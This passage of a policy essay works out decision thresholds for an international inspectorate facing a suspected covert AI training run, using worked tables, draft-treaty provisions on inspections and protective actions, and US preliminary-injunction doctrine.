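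If the starting date is also uncertain, the inspectorate should calculate the finishing probabilities for each possible start, average them, weighting each by how likely that start is, and only then divide. It should redo the calculation whenever a report changes one of the inputs.

The economic limit on long runs matters most when the total is uncertain. The estimate then leaves an 18% chance that the run lasts more than nine months. If the inspectorate could rule this out, the risk in week 32 would be 15% instead of 6%, because the run would have little time left to finish. Under a treaty that raised the limit to two years, the risk that week would still be 6%.

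## What should an authority do, week by week, about a suspected run?

Once the inspectorate has estimated the weekly completion risk, it can work out its thresholds for the whole run in advance. Suppose it thinks a real run would be equally likely to finish in any week from 17 to 24. Reports arrive every Monday and are right 80% of the time. A shutdown takes effect at once, and a wrongful one does three times as much harm as a rightful one prevents (A = 3B).

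The completion risk is zero before week 17 and one in eight in week 17. If the run has not finished, the risk rises to one in seven in week 18, one in four in week 21 and certainty in week 24. With these risks, the rule for one more report gives the thresholds below. The last column shows the thresholds for an inspection instead of a shutdown.

| Monday of week | Completion risk that week | Shutdown, completion visible | Shutdown, completion invisible | Inspection, completion visible |
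|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or earlier | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 17 | 13% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 14% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 19 | 17% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 21 | 25% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 22 | 33% | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

If the inspectorate would see that a run had finished, its shutdown threshold falls from week 17 onwards, slowly at first. If it would not see this, the threshold falls to 0.89 and then rises. By the start of week 24, seven out of eight real runs would already have finished, so a shutdown would probably come too late.

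The rule leaves out every report after the next one. Counting them all raises the visible-completion threshold from 0.89 to 0.92 in week 17 and from 0.87 to 0.88 in week 20, and makes almost no difference from week 21. The increase is largest in week 16, from 0.92 to 0.98, when waiting still does no harm. An inspectorate that can stop a run at once should therefore almost always keep collecting reports until week 17.

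After that, time alone does not justify a shutdown on this schedule. Suppose p is 0.86 in week 17, just short of the threshold, and then the reports stop. If no finished run appears in the next four weeks, p falls to 0.75. The threshold also falls, but only to 0.86, so the inspectorate is further from acting than before and would need new evidence to justify a shutdown. The result could be different if the run were especially likely to finish in one particular week, because the risk might then grow fast enough for the threshold to fall below p.

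### When an order takes three weeks to work

Now suppose a shutdown order takes three weeks to have any effect, perhaps because the host government has to enforce it. Every date in the calendar then moves three weeks earlier. The authority can wait without losing anything only until week 14, and the last useful order goes out in week 21, because a later one would take effect after the run had finished.

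If nobody can see whether the run has finished, the thresholds move with the dates, rising from 0.89 in week 14 to 0.96 in week 21. If completion is visible, the dates move but the threshold no longer falls to 0.75. It rises from 0.89 in week 14 to 0.91 in week 17 and 0.92 in week 21. An order sent in week 21 has only a one-in-four chance of reaching a real run in time, but it harms an innocent facility as much as an earlier order would.

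A slow authority therefore has to decide before the weeks in which weaker evidence is enough. It has fewer reports to go on, and it still needs strong evidence at its last chance to decide. If it could act at once, it would get three more reports before the risky period and could accept weaker evidence late in the run.

### Why cheap, reversible steps come first

The inspectorate has milder options than a shutdown. Suppose it can send inspectors, and a visit to an innocent facility does a ninth of the harm that stopping a real run prevents (A = B/9). The one-shot threshold is then 0.10. If the inspectors enter at once, always find the truth and stop any real run, the rule gives the thresholds in the last column of the table, which fall from 0.31 before week 17 to 0.10 in week 24.

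So an inspectorate at p = 0.37 would never have enough evidence for a shutdown on this calendar, but it would have enough for an inspection in every week. The case for inspection depends on the inspectors being able to find a run. If they would miss half of all real runs, the expected benefit of an inspection halves and the one-shot threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

The possibility of an inspection also raises the threshold for a shutdown. Suppose the inspectors need a week. An immediate shutdown protects against a run that finishes during that week, but it risks a wrongful shutdown that the inspectors would have prevented. If h is the completion risk for the week, shutting down first is better only if

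p × h × B > (1 − p) × (3B − B/9)

This requires p to be above 0.96 in week 17, 0.92 in week 21 and 0.85 in week 23. When the only alternative is another ordinary report, the thresholds for those weeks are 0.89, 0.86 and 0.80. Before week 17, h is zero, so the inspectorate should always inspect first.

The authority could also order the facility to pause while the inspectors work. Suppose an innocent operator loses B/4 from a week's pause. Adding a pause to the inspection is worthwhile if p × h × B is greater than (1 − p) × B/4, which requires p to be above 0.67 in week 17, 0.50 in week 21 and 0.33 in week 23. In week 24 an inspection alone would come too late, but an inspection with a pause is worthwhile if p is above 0.27. The threshold for a pause falls so steeply because the only benefit of a pause is to prevent the run from finishing before the inspectorate knows more. With these numbers,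 if the operator obeys, a pause with an inspection is always better than an immediate permanent shutdown.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a similar ladder of responses to ambiguous findings. It starts with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation of the suspicious site or staff, and then by more intrusive checks than the parties would normally allow. In extreme cases, the verifying side could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its chips. The last step is a partial penalty, or one that applies only with some probability, to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of several ambiguous ones.

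A pause could have a high economic cost. It would also give assurance only about declared chips, so an inspectorate could not confirm that a hidden second site had stopped.

A suspect's refusal to cooperate with the early steps is also evidence. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation from a refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach. If half of guilty operators would turn inspectors away but only 5% of innocent ones would, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise p from 0.30 to 0.81. Innocent refusals could be much more common at military sites, where the owner has secrets unrelated to AI, which would make a refusal there weaker evidence.

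### How the draft agreement compares

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also has milder and harsher measures, but it describes the evidence each requires in words, not numbers. A government with a concern notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for such a reply. Scher and colleagues chose five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may have to be shortened.

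A government can also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. *How to Catch a GPU* found such inspections in six of the eight sets of proposals it compared. Under the draft, the host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours of the call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Someone could still send a copy of a model out over the network, so the announcement might make a guilty developer hurry.

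These time limits fit the calendar only if the inspectorate starts early. If a shutdown takes three weeks, the inspectors must report their findings by the Monday of week 14. Someone therefore has to raise the concern by the Monday of week 12, to allow five days for clarification, a day for access and a week inside the building. That leaves about a day for the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, to approve the visit. The articles on inspections and disputes set no time limit for the Council's approval.

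Approval may be the hardest part, because an inspection needs consensus on the Council. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Each country would also face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. This limit makes a wasted visit more harmful, since the inspectorate may need that visit later for a stronger suspicion.

The procedure for using force is looser, so a state could find it procedurally easier to bomb a building than to inspect it. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, a member state may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, but the state does not need the Council's approval beforehand, and the Council reviews each action only afterwards.

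The drafters point out that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and they set short time limits in the hope that states will wait for a ruling. Under the theory of graded thresholds, however, the measure that does the least harm when it is wrong should need the least evidence and the fewest signatures. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, is closer to this. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours.

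The draft requires states to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The *Summary*, a shorter account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the drafters work, also limits force to emergencies and cases where the alternatives have failed.

This exception lets a state skip steps, but the evidence must still be "credible" however little time is left. "Credible" is vague enough that a state in a hurry could read almost any standard into it. The one-shot threshold would at least set a minimum.

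That minimum could be high for a military strike, because a mistaken strike might destroy the agreement itself, and A has to include that harm. Plan A is a detailed proposal for a US–China agreement on AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. If a mistaken strike would do 19 times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the state should not strike below p = 0.95, even on the last day.

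The draft puts the burden of proof on operators of declared facilities. If the available checks cannot give enough assurance that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has shown that a violation is likely. This makes sense if temporarily halting an innocent operator does much less harm than missing a run. Operators would also know the condition in advance. The inspectorate has no such arrangement at a hidden facility, so it needs evidence before it can act.

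### Why the time to respond may shrink

A procedure that is fast enough when an agreement begins may be too slow two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. The leader's AI is six months ahead, and both countries stop improving their systems but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must notice and respond before the follower catches up.

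At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The visible gap between them would not have changed, but the follower would have more chips and could close it faster.

Gan concludes that a fixed response standard fails. Suppose the agreement requires each side to detect a secret restart within a year, which is soon enough at the beginning of the pause. If the follower restarts in month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the leader has met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery. A longer agreement therefore needs a standard that tightens over time, an earlier date for ending the pause, or other safeguards.

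In the same model, slow procedures shorten the period in which both sides are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. That period lasts until month 18.9 if a country can respond as soon as it detects cheating, until month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

These numbers are illustrative, as Gan says. The six-month lead and the initial 12 months come from a scenario, and the values that the two countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. The draft agreement would let the Council limit chip production, which could slow the decline. A stronger rival would catch up sooner. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, even at the start.

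The trend toward shorter runs matters more to an inspectorate than the exact figures. If secret runs became shorter in the same proportion over two years, a run that would once have finished in weeks 17 to 24 would finish in about weeks 8 to 12. Two weeks of clarification and inspection would then take a quarter of the time before the risky period instead of an eighth. The inspectorate would have to recalculate its calendar for each new case, and the agreement would need shorter time limits.

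### How courts decide before the proof is complete

Courts have long had to act before they know who is right. In the United States, a party to a lawsuit can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. *Preliminary Injunctions in Pharmaceutical Litigation* (Cameron, 2011) lists what the applicant must show: that it is reasonably likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

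Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, an appeal about a supplier that had dropped its distributor, turned much of this into a formula. The court should grant the injunction if

P × (harm to the applicant if the court wrongly refuses) > (1 − P) × (harm to the other side if the court wrongly grants)

where P is the probability that the applicant is in the right. This is the one-shot rule, with A as the harm from a wrongful order and B as the harm from a wrongful refusal.

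Both harms in the formula are irreparable, meaning that the final judgment could not put them right. Federal courts also normally make the applicant provide security, which can compensate the other side if the order was a mistake. An authority could similarly lower A by paying innocent operators for the days they lose. Compensation would not restore a customer's trust or a military secret, so some of A would remain.

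Urgency matters under the same requirement. The court needs to act before the trial only if the harm would happen before then, and if the harm would happen next week, the court has to decide on the evidence it has. The formula has no term for the evidence that another week might bring, but judges can deal with that separately by issuing a temporary restraining order. They can do this very quickly, sometimes before the other side has heard about it. An order issued without notice normally lasts no more than 14 days, a pause that gives both sides time to prepare for a proper hearing.

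Many lawyers disliked the formula. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls Posner's efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" and urges courts to resist further attempts to quantify procedure. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will wrote separately to defend the traditional standards, and mentioned criticism that the new approach virtually abolished judges' customary discretion.

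An inspectorate has less reason to object to numbers, because it may compare many similar facilities over several years and needs to treat them alike. But the critics are right to worry about false precision. An inspectorate cannot measure the harm from a dangerous AI model precisely, any more than a judge can measure irreparable harm to a hospital supplier. The formula makes the ratio A/B explicit, but choosing that ratio is still a political judgement.

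Some courts refuse to make that judgement. *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (2023) opens with a 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court suspended a federal rule on vaccination and testing at large employers. The government expected the rule to save over 6,500 lives. The majority wrote, "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs", and left the tradeoffs to elected officials. The same division would suit an agreement on AI. Governments could set A/B when they sign it, and the inspectorate would estimate only p and the date.

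### Should the standard be fixed?

Some would prefer the same standard of evidence every week, partly because it is predictable. Muscato writes in *The Preliminary Injunction in Business Litigation* (2007), "Business planning favors predictability." An operator that knows the standard can keep the records it would need to clear itself. If the standard depends on the inspectorate's private estimate of when the run will finish, the operator cannot tell how much suspicion would lead the inspectorate to act.

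Officials could also invent urgency. In week 17, an official who wants to shut a facility down needs p = 0.89. If he persuades his colleagues that the completion risk that week is 50% instead of 13%, he needs only 0.80, even with no new evidence of a violation. Estimated completion dates are easy to manipulate because outsiders know so little about a developer's plans.

Suspects could also exploit a standard that changes as the deadline approaches. A developer might leak a false schedule showing an autumn finish, so that the inspectorate keeps waiting while the run ends in June. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that violators of a ban would turn to covert methods such as spreading a run over many sites. A developer who knew the inspectorate's calendar could put the most effort into hiding in the weeks when weaker evidence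 would be enough.

The table compares four rules in two cases to show how much a fixed standard would give up. Both cases use the same calendar as before, with visible completion and immediate shutdown. In the first, the inspectorate is at p = 0.50 in week 13 and would gain 0.50B on average if it knew the truth. In the second, the suspicion only arises in week 22, at p = 0.80.

| Rule | Expected gain, p = 0.50 in week 13 | Expected gain, p = 0.80 in week 22 |
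|---|---|---|
| Best threshold each week | 0.40B | 0.31B |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.39B | 0.15B |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 0.37B | 0.31B |
| Fixed at 0.75 | 0.12B | 0.20B |

A fixed standard of 0.95 does almost as well as the best plan when the suspicion starts early, but it gives up half of the possible gain when the suspicion starts late. A standard of 0.85 loses about 8% in the first case and nothing in the second. In the early case, the worst choice is 0.75, which is the right standard for the last week. At that standard, the inspectorate acts on a single incriminating report when it could have waited for several more without losing anything.

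The loss at 0.85 comes entirely from shutdowns before week 17. If the inspectorate keeps that standard but promises not to shut anything down before the earliest possible finishing date, it does as well as the best plan in both cases. It would not match the best plan exactly with weaker reports, which move p in smaller steps. Still, supporters of a fixed standard have a good case here, because an authority can get most of the benefit of a moving threshold from one number and one date.

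An authority can also make a moving threshold predictable by publishing it before any case arises. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) similarly proposes that organisations that delegate decisions to AI systems file a record with an expiry date, an alarm level and a fallback. An organisation that continued past the expiry date without renewing would breach a filed duty, so a court would not have to decide what was reasonable. An inspectorate could likewise publish A/B, its rule and a table of thresholds for each measure. Such a table would be a decision procedure, which the commentary *AI 2040* criticises Plan A for lacking.

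The authority needs a different safeguard against invented urgency. One team could estimate p and another the finishing date, without seeing the first team's result. The second team would record its estimate early and change it only when it learned something new about the chips, the power supply or the starting date. If officials still exaggerated the urgency, the one-shot threshold would limit the damage, because when A = 3B, no claim about the date can justify a shutdown if p is below 0.75.

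Such a team would currently have little to work with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it reviews has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. The two governments would also have to agree on who makes the estimates. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the United States nor China has a body with clear authority to evaluate advanced models. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties must still trust the inspectors, the evidence standards and the bodies that settle disputes, however good the monitoring is.

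Suspects can also adapt to a fixed standard, by keeping the evidence against them just below it. Under a moving standard, concealment can lower the threshold for acting against them. If it makes future reports right only 60% of the time instead of 80%, those reports are less worth waiting for, and the threshold in week 17 drops from 0.89 to 0.79. A false schedule is harder to counter, so the inspectorate should give little weight to any date the suspect provides, especially a late one.

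Finally, someone should review each action afterwards, as the draft agreement requires for Protective Actions. The reviewers should ask whether the evidence and the date estimate were sound at the time. One mistaken shutdown does not prove that the inspectorate broke its rule, because a quarter of shutdowns at exactly p = 0.75 should turn out to be mistakes. Over many cases, the reviewers could compare the actual share of mistakes with the expected share, but this check is weak when there are few cases. Out of 20 such shutdowns, anywhere from two to nine mistakes would be unsurprising.

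The dates are easier to check. When inspectors stop a real run, reviewers can use its records to see when it would have finished and compare that with the estimate. If the estimates are repeatedly too early, either the officials have been exaggerating the urgency or their method is biased, and the inspectorate should correct its calendar before using it again.
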